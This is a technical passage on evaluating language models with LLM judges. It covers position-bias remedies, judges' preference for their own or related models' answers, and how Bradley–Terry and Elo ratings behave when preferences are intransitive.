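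Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options barely changed the bias, while adding two worked examples of scores reduced it by about a third. Varying the order was more effective. Averaging over three orders produced 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that came from averaging over ten, and five orders produced 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times produced only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Agreement with people improved mainly for strongly biased judges, so a tester whose judge has little bias would gain little.

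### Comparing the remedies

The table shows the result each remedy would give for comparisons between two answers, using the judge in the worked example. The order term is 2.35 and the true lead is 87 points. The results are calculated assuming many verdicts, the same log-odds on every prompt and independent errors.

| Remedy | Judge calls per prompt | Reported lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | 28 |
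| Both orders, averaged | 2 | 28 |
| Inconsistent pairs count as half-wins | 2 | 28 |
| Inconsistent pairs dropped | 2 | 174 |
| Order term estimated with the ratings | 1 or 2 | 87 |

#### Random order

Choosing the order at random prevents a consistent advantage for either model, but one model may still get the favoured position more often by chance. With 805 prompts, the standard error of A's win rate in the example is 1.8 percentage points. Assigning each order to half of the prompts removes this imbalance and cuts the standard error to 1.0 percentage points. Neither method needs extra judge calls.

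Randomising the order of the answers does not help when only one verdict matters, such as which of two research hypotheses to pursue, because the favoured position still goes to one hypothesis at random.

#### Both orders

Some judges can cost too much to run on every pair in both orders. When Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared answers in different languages in *Fairness or Fluency?*, they ran most judges in both orders, but their budget limited GPT-5.1 to one. GPT-5.1's results in that test could therefore include position bias.

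Judging each pair in both orders may be only slightly more accurate than making the same number of judgments without deliberately swapping the answers. Wang and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with the majority view of three people on the 80 questions. With six judgments per question, GPT-4's accuracy was 60.9% without deliberate swapping and 62.5% with three judgments in each order. ChatGPT's rose from 55.6% to 58.7%. These gains amount to one to three questions. Asking for the explanation before the scores raised accuracy by 3.8 points for GPT-4 and 8.2 for ChatGPT, with no additional judgments.

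Averaging results over both answer orders is adequate for deciding which of two models is better, because it ranks each pair correctly. It is less suitable for measuring rating gaps, and especially for comparing gaps from different judges, because it shrinks the gaps by an amount that varies by judge.

If the judge's software gives the probabilities of its verdicts, the tester can avoid the shrinkage by averaging the log-odds instead of the win rates. This method follows from a result by Cai and colleagues. In the example, the average of 2.85 and −1.85 is 0.5, the true value, and half the difference between them is the order term, 2.35. How well this works depends on how closely the judge fits the model of a constant order term.

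#### Calling inconsistent pairs ties

Some testers award a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and call everything else a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, this gives the same scores as averaging the two results, because an answer that wins once and loses once gets half a point under either method.

Dropping the inconsistent pairs exaggerates A's lead. Out of 1,000 pairs, the judge in the example would pick A in both orders on about 128 and B in both orders on about 47. A wins 73% of these consistent verdicts, which corresponds to a lead of 174 points, twice the true lead. Requiring a model to win twice makes the better model's advantage look larger. The Davidson model of ties, fitted to this pair, also gives 174 points. Calling inconsistent pairs ties can therefore shrink a gap or exaggerate it, depending on how the rating method handles ties.

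#### Estimating the order term

Joint estimation fits the order term and the ratings together in one model. BayesJudge and DIAL, Cai and colleagues' method for combining LLM and human verdicts, both do this with a separate order term for each judge.

Correcting for position can improve predictions and change which model ranks first. Liu and colleagues found that adding position terms reduced prediction error (logistic loss) on new verdicts by 14–23% across four datasets. On MT-Bench, the fit ranked Claude v1 first without position terms and GPT-4 first with them, as human voters did. Cai and colleagues tested an extreme case in which only 5% of the comparisons used the swapped order. Predictions of human verdicts became much worse when the fit ignored order but remained stable when it accounted for order.

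Joint estimation does not require both orders for every pair, but the order has to vary enough to separate the order term from the difference in ratings. If a judge compares A and B only with A first, log-odds of 2.85 in A's favour could mean a lead of 0.5 and an order term of 2.35, or a lead of 2.85 and no bias. The same problem affects a fixed-baseline evaluation that always puts the baseline second. Every other model gets the same advantage, so the ranking among those models is still right, but their leads over the baseline are wrong.

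Comparisons that form a loop can separate bias from quality even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C and A before C. Adding the log-odds from the first two comparisons and subtracting those from the third gives the position-bias term b. But this calculation assumes that the judge's underlying preferences fit a single scale. If they don't, the inconsistency can appear as position bias in the fit, and position bias can also produce apparent cycles. Showing at least some pairs in both orders is a safer way to estimate b.

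The method also assumes that a judge's order term is the same for all answers, which the 2023 results give some reason to doubt. If ties count as losses for Vicuna, its win rates with ChatGPT as judge imply an order term of about −2.6 when the opponent was ChatGPT and −1.4 when it was Alpaca. Differences between questions may explain part of this gap, but using one number per judge is probably a simplification. The greater effect of order on close answers is still consistent with a constant order term, which changes more verdicts when the quality gap is small.

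Adding unnecessary bias terms can also make it harder to identify the best items. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this by simulating an unbiased judge and a limited number of comparisons. A model with bias terms found 79% of the best items, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model found 86%. If a judge has little position bias, balancing the order of the answers may therefore be enough without a bias term.

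Strong biases are harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues simulated one judge with a bias coefficient of 0 and another with a coefficient of 2.0. BayesJudge estimated 0.01 for the unbiased judge but only 1.40 for the biased one. Subtracting that estimate would leave 30% of the bias in place, although the paper describes the recovery as accurate.

Even a perfect estimate of the order term cannot recover information that the verdicts do not contain. With an order term of 2.35, each verdict provides about a third as much information about the gap in the example as one from an unbiased judge, so the same precision requires nearly three times as many verdicts. With an order term of 4.70, it requires more than 20 times as many. In the data that Liu and colleagues analysed, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in over 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. After accounting for position,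 they detected no remaining response to quality in their test, so the sensible remedy is to replace that judge.

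## Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. Measuring it requires independent information about quality, because a judge's answers may have a high win rate because they are better. Swapping the order of the answers cannot reveal self-preference, since a judge can favour its own answer in both orders.

### Separating bias from merit

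Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split a judge's apparent bias into two parts. Suppose a model compares its own answers with another model's, and a trusted reference, such as an answer key, shows which answer is really better. Three numbers then describe the judge:

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better.
- ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.
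- LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is better.

The bias is the win rate the judge gives itself minus the win rate it deserves:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is the credit a judge wrongly gives itself when it votes for its own answer although the other is better. The second is the credit it wrongly loses when it votes for the other answer although its own is better.

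If Acc is 0.5, ILSP is 0.4 and LSP is 0.85, wrongly favouring its own answers adds 20 percentage points to the judge's win rate, and wrongly rejecting them removes 7.5. The judge gives itself a win rate of 62.5% when it deserves 50%, so it appears to lead an equal opponent by 89 rating points.

This formula counts ordinary mistakes as well as favouritism. A judge that picks winners at random favours nobody, and has an ILSP and an LSP of 0.5. If its own answers are better in only 10% of comparisons, it still gives itself half the wins, which is a bias of 40 points. If its answers are better in 90%, the bias is −40 points. An incompetent judge that also writes poor answers will therefore look strongly self-preferring.

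### Recognition or familiarity?

One explanation is that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 compare their own news summaries with those written by people and by each other. The models tended to prefer their own, most strongly when a person had written the alternative. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

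The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. Across the trained versions, self-preference rose linearly with recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels, lay on the same line. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as their own. There was no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

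Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. Training also made the models generally more confident in their verdicts, which could have moved both scores away from 50% and created some of the correlation. The study did not compare the models' preferences with people's, so it could not show how much of the self-preference was undeserved.

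*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) made that comparison using votes from Arena and proposed a different explanation. Among the pairs that included an answer from GPT-4, people preferred that answer in 1,960, and GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. People preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them only 42.5% of the time. The difference of 52.0 percentage points was the largest among eight judges.

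That number looks alarming partly because it weights the 278 pairs as heavily as the 1,960. In the same data, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate of 89.9% and people gave it 87.6%, so the bias by the formula above is only 2.3 percentage points. Human votes are also noisy. When a model wins 88% of votes, some of its losses probably come from votes that most people would disagree with, and a fair judge that also disagrees with them will look biased.

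Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each successive token. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model.

If two texts are equally familiar to a judge, the recognition account predicts that it will still somewhat favour its own, while the familiarity account predicts that it will not. Wataoka and colleagues found that four of six open models treated their own answers and other models' answers of similar perplexity about equally, which supports the familiarity account. They could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias.

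In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found some evidence for recognition. Their judges decided whether an output met a specific criterion, and for two of the three benchmarks a program could check the decision. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed failures by unrelated models. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

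With nine open models as judges, the ratio for code was 1.48 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61) even among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge identified its code as its own and 0.72 when it failed to. On medical answers and simple instructions, the low-perplexity ratios were close to 1. The result for code fits recognition better than familiarity, but causation could also run the other way, because a judge may be more willing to claim code it believes is correct.

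#### What a label does

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences and then score the selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no new text, so a judge could not favour its own phrasing. Each model's choices still formed a pattern, and a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

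Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. The estimated advantage was 0.003 points when they excluded two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores, and 0.18 points when they included them. However, an analysis of all ten judges that let the effect vary by judge found no significant self-preference.

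Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, compared with about 4.5 for those labelled as another model's, regardless of their real source. Telling a judge that it is the author can therefore raise the scores it gives. The blind results suggest that judges don't recognise their own selections from the pattern of choices alone, so wording is the more likely source of self-preference in ordinary comparisons.

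### Answer keys and outside judges

Two studies from 2025 tried to separate deserved from undeserved self-preference. One of them, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics and programming. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but much of this preference was correct because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference remained mainly on questions the judge had answered badly, and having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced it.

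Most open-ended prompts have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as outside judges. Its DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the outside judges give them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B, while the outside judges gave them 54.5%, a DBG score of −2.2 percentage points. Qwen therefore rated its answers slightly lower than the outside judges did, although comparing its rating only with Llama's, which was 50.0%, would have suggested mild self-preference.

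The outside judges are a reasonable but imprecise substitute for people. On 100 pairs, the judges gave one model a 66% win rate and people gave it 63%, but the judges and people agreed on only 74 of the pairs. Each comparison between models used 500 prompts, so a DBG score of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Small judges had much larger scores. When each judge compared its own answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B a score of 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. But a very small model will usually write the worse answer, and if it also judges at random, its DBG score will be close to 50 minus the few percent of wins it deserves, which is about what Qwen2.5-0.5B scored.

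### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed a test based on this objection. They start with a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference model's, and measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace the judge's answer with a third model's, also worse than the reference answer, and measure again. If the judge is just as likely to vote for the third model's answer, its first vote was probably a mistake rather than self-preference. They count as bias only the amount by which the judge is more likely to vote for its own answer than for the third model's.

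The team applied this test to four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. Judges' general uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or favoured the third model. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

In the worked example, if 90% of the ILSP of 0.4 were explained, the judge would give another model's worse answers a probability of 0.36. Self-preference would then account for about 15 of the 89 unearned points. The other 74 points would still distort the rating, but an unrelated judge of similar ability might well give them too.

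The average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when the judge favours the third model's answer over its own. These cancel some of the bias that remains elsewhere. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average only to about 85%, so the main finding holds. The variation between judges is more important:

| Judge | Test | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for third model's worse answer | Excess |
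|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | MATH-500 | 42.7% | 41.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B effectively chooses at random. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-72B was the only one of 11 judges to keep a significant bias on all three tests with answer keys (mathematics, programming and general knowledge). However, it rarely gave worse answers than the reference models, so each of these results rests on only 20 to 50 questions. Llama-3.3-70B kept a large bias in general knowledge and a smaller one in programming, but had none in mathematics. Gemma-2-9B's bias appeared only on open-ended tasks.

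GPT-4's negative result contradicts the original evidence for recognition, which came partly from the same kind of summaries. But the third models in that test included Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, both newer than GPT-4. Their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's while still losing to the reference, and a judge would then be right to favour them. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this problem and found that the third models' win rates were similar to the judges' overall. Restricting the test to third models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge also produced consistent results.

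The swap tests for recognition better than it tests for familiarity. A judge that favours text that seems familiar may favour another model's fluent wrong answer as much as its own, and the method subtracts that shared advantage. A judge could therefore strongly favour familiar text and still pass the test.

The team also retested the claim that judges show less self-preference when they reason before giving a verdict. The effect was inconsistent, and Qwen models often became more biased. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

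### What newer judges do

Most of the judges in the swap test are old and fairly weak. Pombal and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge whether code passes specific tests, and it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's decisions were correct, so the ratio compares two small error rates, but it is still too large to be chance (95% interval 17 to 25).

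To check whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to spot, the researchers compared it with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' code had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code, depending on the other model. This check resembles the swap test, but its result is much less reassuring for a strong judge.

A model may overrate its own answers without favouring them. If it misunderstands a problem while writing code, it may misunderstand it again while checking the code, and will then accept its mistake without recognising the code as its own. The effect on a leaderboard is the same whatever the cause. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, compared with the verdicts of a five-model panel.

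*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. In the table, 1 is the best rank. The first two columns are derived from the study's win rates and bias estimates.

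| Judge | Place given to its own answers | Place given by the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

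All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its answers above 89.5% of the competing ones, while the other judges' rankings imply a figure just under 50%. A tester who used only that judge would get a very different leaderboard.

These differences can't be used to rank the judges fairly by bias. The other judges already gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so its own verdicts could improve that rank by at most 1.0, and they improved it by nearly that much. But the other judges also ranked Opus first more often than any other model, so Opus may have been right. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet known how much of each difference comes from the judge's errors and how much from errors by the other seven.

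Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt left the average difference almost unchanged, at 1.26 places, and revealing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09. Labels had a strong effect in the story experiment, perhaps because Chae and colleagues told the judge that a selection was its own. Ansari and colleagues gave product names, and a model may not know which one refers to itself. In either case, hiding the names is not an adequate safeguard.

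### Bias towards related models

A judge may also favour models from its own family, meaning models by the same developer that share training data or methods. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families compared answers by models from those families, but no judge assessed its own answers.

Comparing how often a judge votes for its own model family with how often it votes for other families is a poor measure of family bias, because it mostly reflects which family writes the best answers. Across the four families, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' Bradley–Terry ratings. It made Qwen look strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi look unbiased.

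Awuni and colleagues instead kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others, so Yi was in fact about as biased as Qwen. Judges from all four families favoured models from their own family, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. For two evenly matched models, that equals about 47 rating points. Adding human verdicts to the analysis as a check on quality did not reduce the effect.

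Familiarity probably explains much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. The judges assigned each token of a relative's text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but the remaining effect was still significant. No judge was given its own answers, so self-recognition cannot explain the pattern unless judges misidentify relatives' text as their own.

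A judge can miss a related model's mistakes more often than its own. In the programming test, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 5.97 for its own failing code and 8.95 for GPT-5's. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that judge images and text. Every model it tested favoured its own answers, and Qwen-based models also tended to favour one another.

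Models from different developers can also be related, because developers often train a model on answers written by another company's stronger model, and the new model may pick up the stronger one's style. Li and others showed in 2025 that judges favour models trained on data the judge had generated, a problem they call preference leakage. It is hard to control because developers do not always disclose where their training data came from, so a judge that appears independent may have generated training data for one of the models it is comparing.

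Chen and colleagues found that two different models both became less self-preferring after being trained on the same data. A plausible reason is that their answers became more alike, so each judge had less of a distinctive style to favour. That would make comparisons between the two fairer, but it could give both an advantage over a third model trained on other data.

### Remedies

#### Excluding relatives

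The simplest remedy is to discard any verdict in which the judge belongs to the same family as exactly one of the two models. This removes the direct advantage of having a related judge, and other judges, if available, can replace the discarded verdicts. It does not detect cases where a model was trained on the judge's outputs without disclosure, and it does not correct errors that an unrelated judge would also make.

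#### Panels

Using a panel of judges spreads the bias across developers but doesn't remove it. Suppose an evaluation picks one of three judges at random for each comparison, each judge comes from a different developer, and judges can assess models from their own developer. If each judge adds 6.7 percentage points to the win rate of its own developer's models, those models gain an average of 2.2 points, or roughly 15 rating points, against models from developers with no judge on the panel. The advantages largely cancel when models from two of the three developers meet, but models from other developers are at a disadvantage against all three.

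Awuni and colleagues found that changing the makeup of the judging panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that represented the four families equally.

Majority votes help most when a judge's self-preference is extreme. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families, the ratio fell from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's failing code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On simple instructions, where self-preference was already weaker, none of the five reductions was statistically significant. Panels fall short partly because their members share mistakes. On criteria that every model had failed, the judges agreed more often than chance about which failures to pass.

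Across 2,497 possible panels of judges, those with more accurate members had higher average self-preference ratios. A tester should therefore check even accurate judges for self-preference.

#### Changing the style

Rewriting both answers in a common style removes some of the cues that a judge might favour. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 do this, the DBG score of one small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. But users also judge style, and the resulting rating applies to rewritten answers that no user would receive.

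#### Activation steering

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a judge's self-preference by changing its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. They took the average difference between the activations behind biased and unbiased verdicts and added it, as a "steering vector", to the judge's activations during later comparisons. They also built vectors by adjusting the numbers step by step until the judge gave the desired verdicts. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three outside models decided which summary was better.

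The best vectors reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified votes for itself, but they also reversed many correct votes. The table shows the results for tests in which the judge did not know who had written each summary. It also includes direct preference optimisation, a standard method of retraining a model on examples of better and worse outputs.

| Method | Unjustified self-votes reversed | Justified self-votes reversed | Correct votes for the other model reversed |
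|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Vector from step-by-step adjustment | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Retraining | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A judge that always voted against its own summary would reverse 100% of the votes in the first two columns and none in the third. The average-difference vector produces nearly this pattern, so it may do little more than make the judge pick the other summary.

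The judge in the worked example is right in 72.5 of 100 comparisons. At these rates, if its mistaken votes against itself stayed the same, the average-difference vector would reduce this to 48 and the other vector to 57. Retraining would raise it to 75, although it corrects only half of the unjustified votes. The estimate for retraining may be too high, because the team trained the judge on all three kinds of vote and may have tested it on some of the same examples.

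## What transitivity means and what a rating does without it

Even a judge with neither position bias nor self-preference can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of ratings can reproduce such a cycle, so any ratings computed from it will misrepresent some of the results.

### From single verdicts to win rates

A judge's verdicts are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Three items form three pairs, so if the judge cannot declare a tie, there are eight possible sets of verdicts. Six are consistent orders and two are cycles, one in each direction, as Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026) set out in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*. A judge that picks at random therefore produces cycles in a quarter of triples on average.

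Win rates need a different definition, because even a clearly better model loses some comparisons. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, gave two definitions while studying how people choose between bets. Both apply when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.
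- Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

The strong version is equivalent to saying that if A beats B at least half the time, then A does at least as well as B against any third opponent.

The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still, because it requires odds to multiply along a chain:

odds that A beats C = (odds that A beats B) × (odds that B beats C)

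Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Each win rate equals odds of 7 to 3. Elo multiplies these odds, so A's odds against C must be 49 to 9 under the model, a win rate of 84.5%. In Elo points, the two leads of 147 add up to 294. The table shows which rules hold for other win rates of A against C.

| A beats C | Weak | Strong | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
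| 60% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 75% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 84.5% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

At 60%, the order A, B, C is still right for every pair, but A does worse against C than B does. At 75%, the win rates fit some numerical scale. Davidson and Marschak proved that for three options, strong transitivity is enough to guarantee a scale on which larger gaps go with higher win rates. Here B would sit halfway between A and C, but the logistic curve is the wrong one for converting those gaps into percentages.

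### How consistent preferences run in a circle

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group of voters can have circular majorities although each voter ranks the candidates consistently. The same thing can happen with one judge and several prompts:

| Prompt | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | A | B | C |
| Fix a program | B | C | A |
| Summarise a report | C | A | B |

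A beats B on the poem and the summary, B beats C on the poem and the program, and C beats A on the program and the summary. Each model beats the next on two of the three prompts, even though the judge's ranking is consistent within each prompt.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always holds meetings at the venue closest to her classroom. A student who offers her two venues at a time and tallies her choices over many weeks finds that she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. The tallies form a cycle even though she always minimises distance, which cannot be circular.

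A cycle of this kind can be only so strong. A consistent order of three models can agree with at most two of the three steps "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Over any mixture of prompts, the three win rates therefore add up to at most 2, an average of two-thirds. Regenwetter and colleagues use an equivalent condition, the triangle inequality, to test whether people's choices are really intransitive.

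If three models form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time, their win rates add up to 2.1. The total could be at most 2 if the judge ranked the models consistently on every prompt, so the judge's preferences must be circular on at least one prompt in ten. Random errors cannot explain the excess, because they pull long-run win rates toward 50%.

Win rates can pass weak stochastic transitivity but break this limit, and they can also meet the limit but fail weak stochastic transitivity. If the judge ranks the models consistently on every prompt, and A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then A must beat C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would still pass weak stochastic transitivity, but it would mean that the judge's preferences are circular on some prompts.

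The distinction has mattered in psychology, where many studies had reported intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of choices from groups of people. In 12 of them, the choice rates fell outside the range that mixtures of consistent orders allow, and only four of these departures were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. They caution that some of the studies did not keep people's successive choices independent.

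#### Many criteria on one prompt

A judge can also produce a cycle on a single prompt if it weighs several criteria. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated performance measures as voters and looked for circular majorities in published results for 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. One cycle came from the questions on formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Response time | Answer length |
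|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

If shorter and faster are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The preferences of a judge that always picks the answer that wins on more criteria would therefore form a cycle. This could not happen if the judge gave each answer one total score, with fixed weights for the criteria.

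Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, which shows that ordinary measures can produce cycles. The count does not measure how often a comparison of three models will be circular, because a single circular triple is enough for a subject to be included. Twenty-three models form 1,771 triples, and three unrelated rankings would make about one in 18 of them circular by chance.

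### What a fit does with a cycle

In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, every model wins 70% of its games against one opponent and 30% against the other. If every pair plays equally often, each model wins half of its games overall. A Bradley–Terry fit matches each model's total wins, so it gives all three the same rating. It then predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

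The outcome changes if some pairs meet more often than others. In the table, A and B play 100 games, B and C play 100 games, and only the number of games between A and C varies.

| A–C games | A's lead over B, and B's over C | Predicted rate at which A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 84% |
| 10 | 109 | 78% |
| 50 | 35 | 60% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 200 | −28 | 42% |

A beats C 30% of the time in every row. When A and C rarely meet, the fit depends almost entirely on A beating B and B beating C, and A's lead over B and B's lead over C each approach the full 147 points. When A and C meet twice as often as the other pairs, the order reverses and C comes first. A scheduler who wanted B to win could get the order B, C, A by having A and B rarely meet. The models behave the same way under every schedule, so the differences in ranking come from the schedule.

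A fixed-baseline evaluation is an extreme schedule because each model is compared only with the baseline. With this cycle, the model that beats the baseline ranks first, so C is first if the baseline is A, A is first if the baseline is B, and B is first if the baseline is C.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever the log-odds do not add up along chains, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which exactly one chain of opponents connects any two players. The rating gap between those two players must then equal the sum of the log-odds along that chain, and a different chain gives a different sum.

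They also proved that any fixed schedule that connects all the players leads to one unique set of final ratings. The problem is easy to miss because the ratings settle and more verdicts narrow their confidence intervals, even though the final values depend on who played whom. Resampling the verdicts cannot reveal this dependence, because every sample comes from the same schedule.

Leaderboards rarely use an even schedule. Both Arena and Artificial Analysis take current ratings into account when they pair models. According to Hamilton and colleagues, ratings may never settle when current ratings determine the pairings, because the ratings in turn depend on which models are paired.

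This matters more when the cycle is stronger. If each model beat the next only 52% of the time, neighbours in the chain A, B, C would be 14 points apart instead of 147. A weak cycle among models that are already close can change which one ranks first, but it cannot change any model's rating by much.

### Wrong predictions without a cycle

Ratings can also put models in the wrong order when the results contain no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, argue that many real games are transitive but not additive. In such games, the better player in every pairing wins more often, but the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C do not sum to the log-odds of A beating C.

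In their example, player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, and player 2 beats player 3 heavily. Suppose each pair plays 100 games, and player 1 wins 55 against each opponent while player 2 wins 95 against player 3. Player 1 then has 110 wins, player 2 has 140 and player 3 has 50.

A Bradley–Terry fit to a round robin always ranks players by total wins, so it puts player 2 first, 77 points ahead of player 1. It predicts that player 2 beats player 1 61% of the time, but the true figure is 45%. If player 1 beats each of the other two 55% of the time, the fit wrongly ranks player 2 above player 1 whenever player 2 beats player 3 more than 65% of the time.

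These results satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but not strong stochastic transitivity, and only violations of the strong form can make the fit rank two players in the wrong order. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the better of two players does at least as well as the other against every opponent, so it wins at least as many games in a round robin and the fit ranks the pair correctly. The predicted win percentages can still be wrong, as they are when a careless judge picks some winners at random.

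The ranking in the example is a mistake only if a ranking should predict who wins each pairing. A user choosing between the top two models would do better with player 1. But player 2 has the higher average score against the field, so someone who cares about that average could defend ranking it first.

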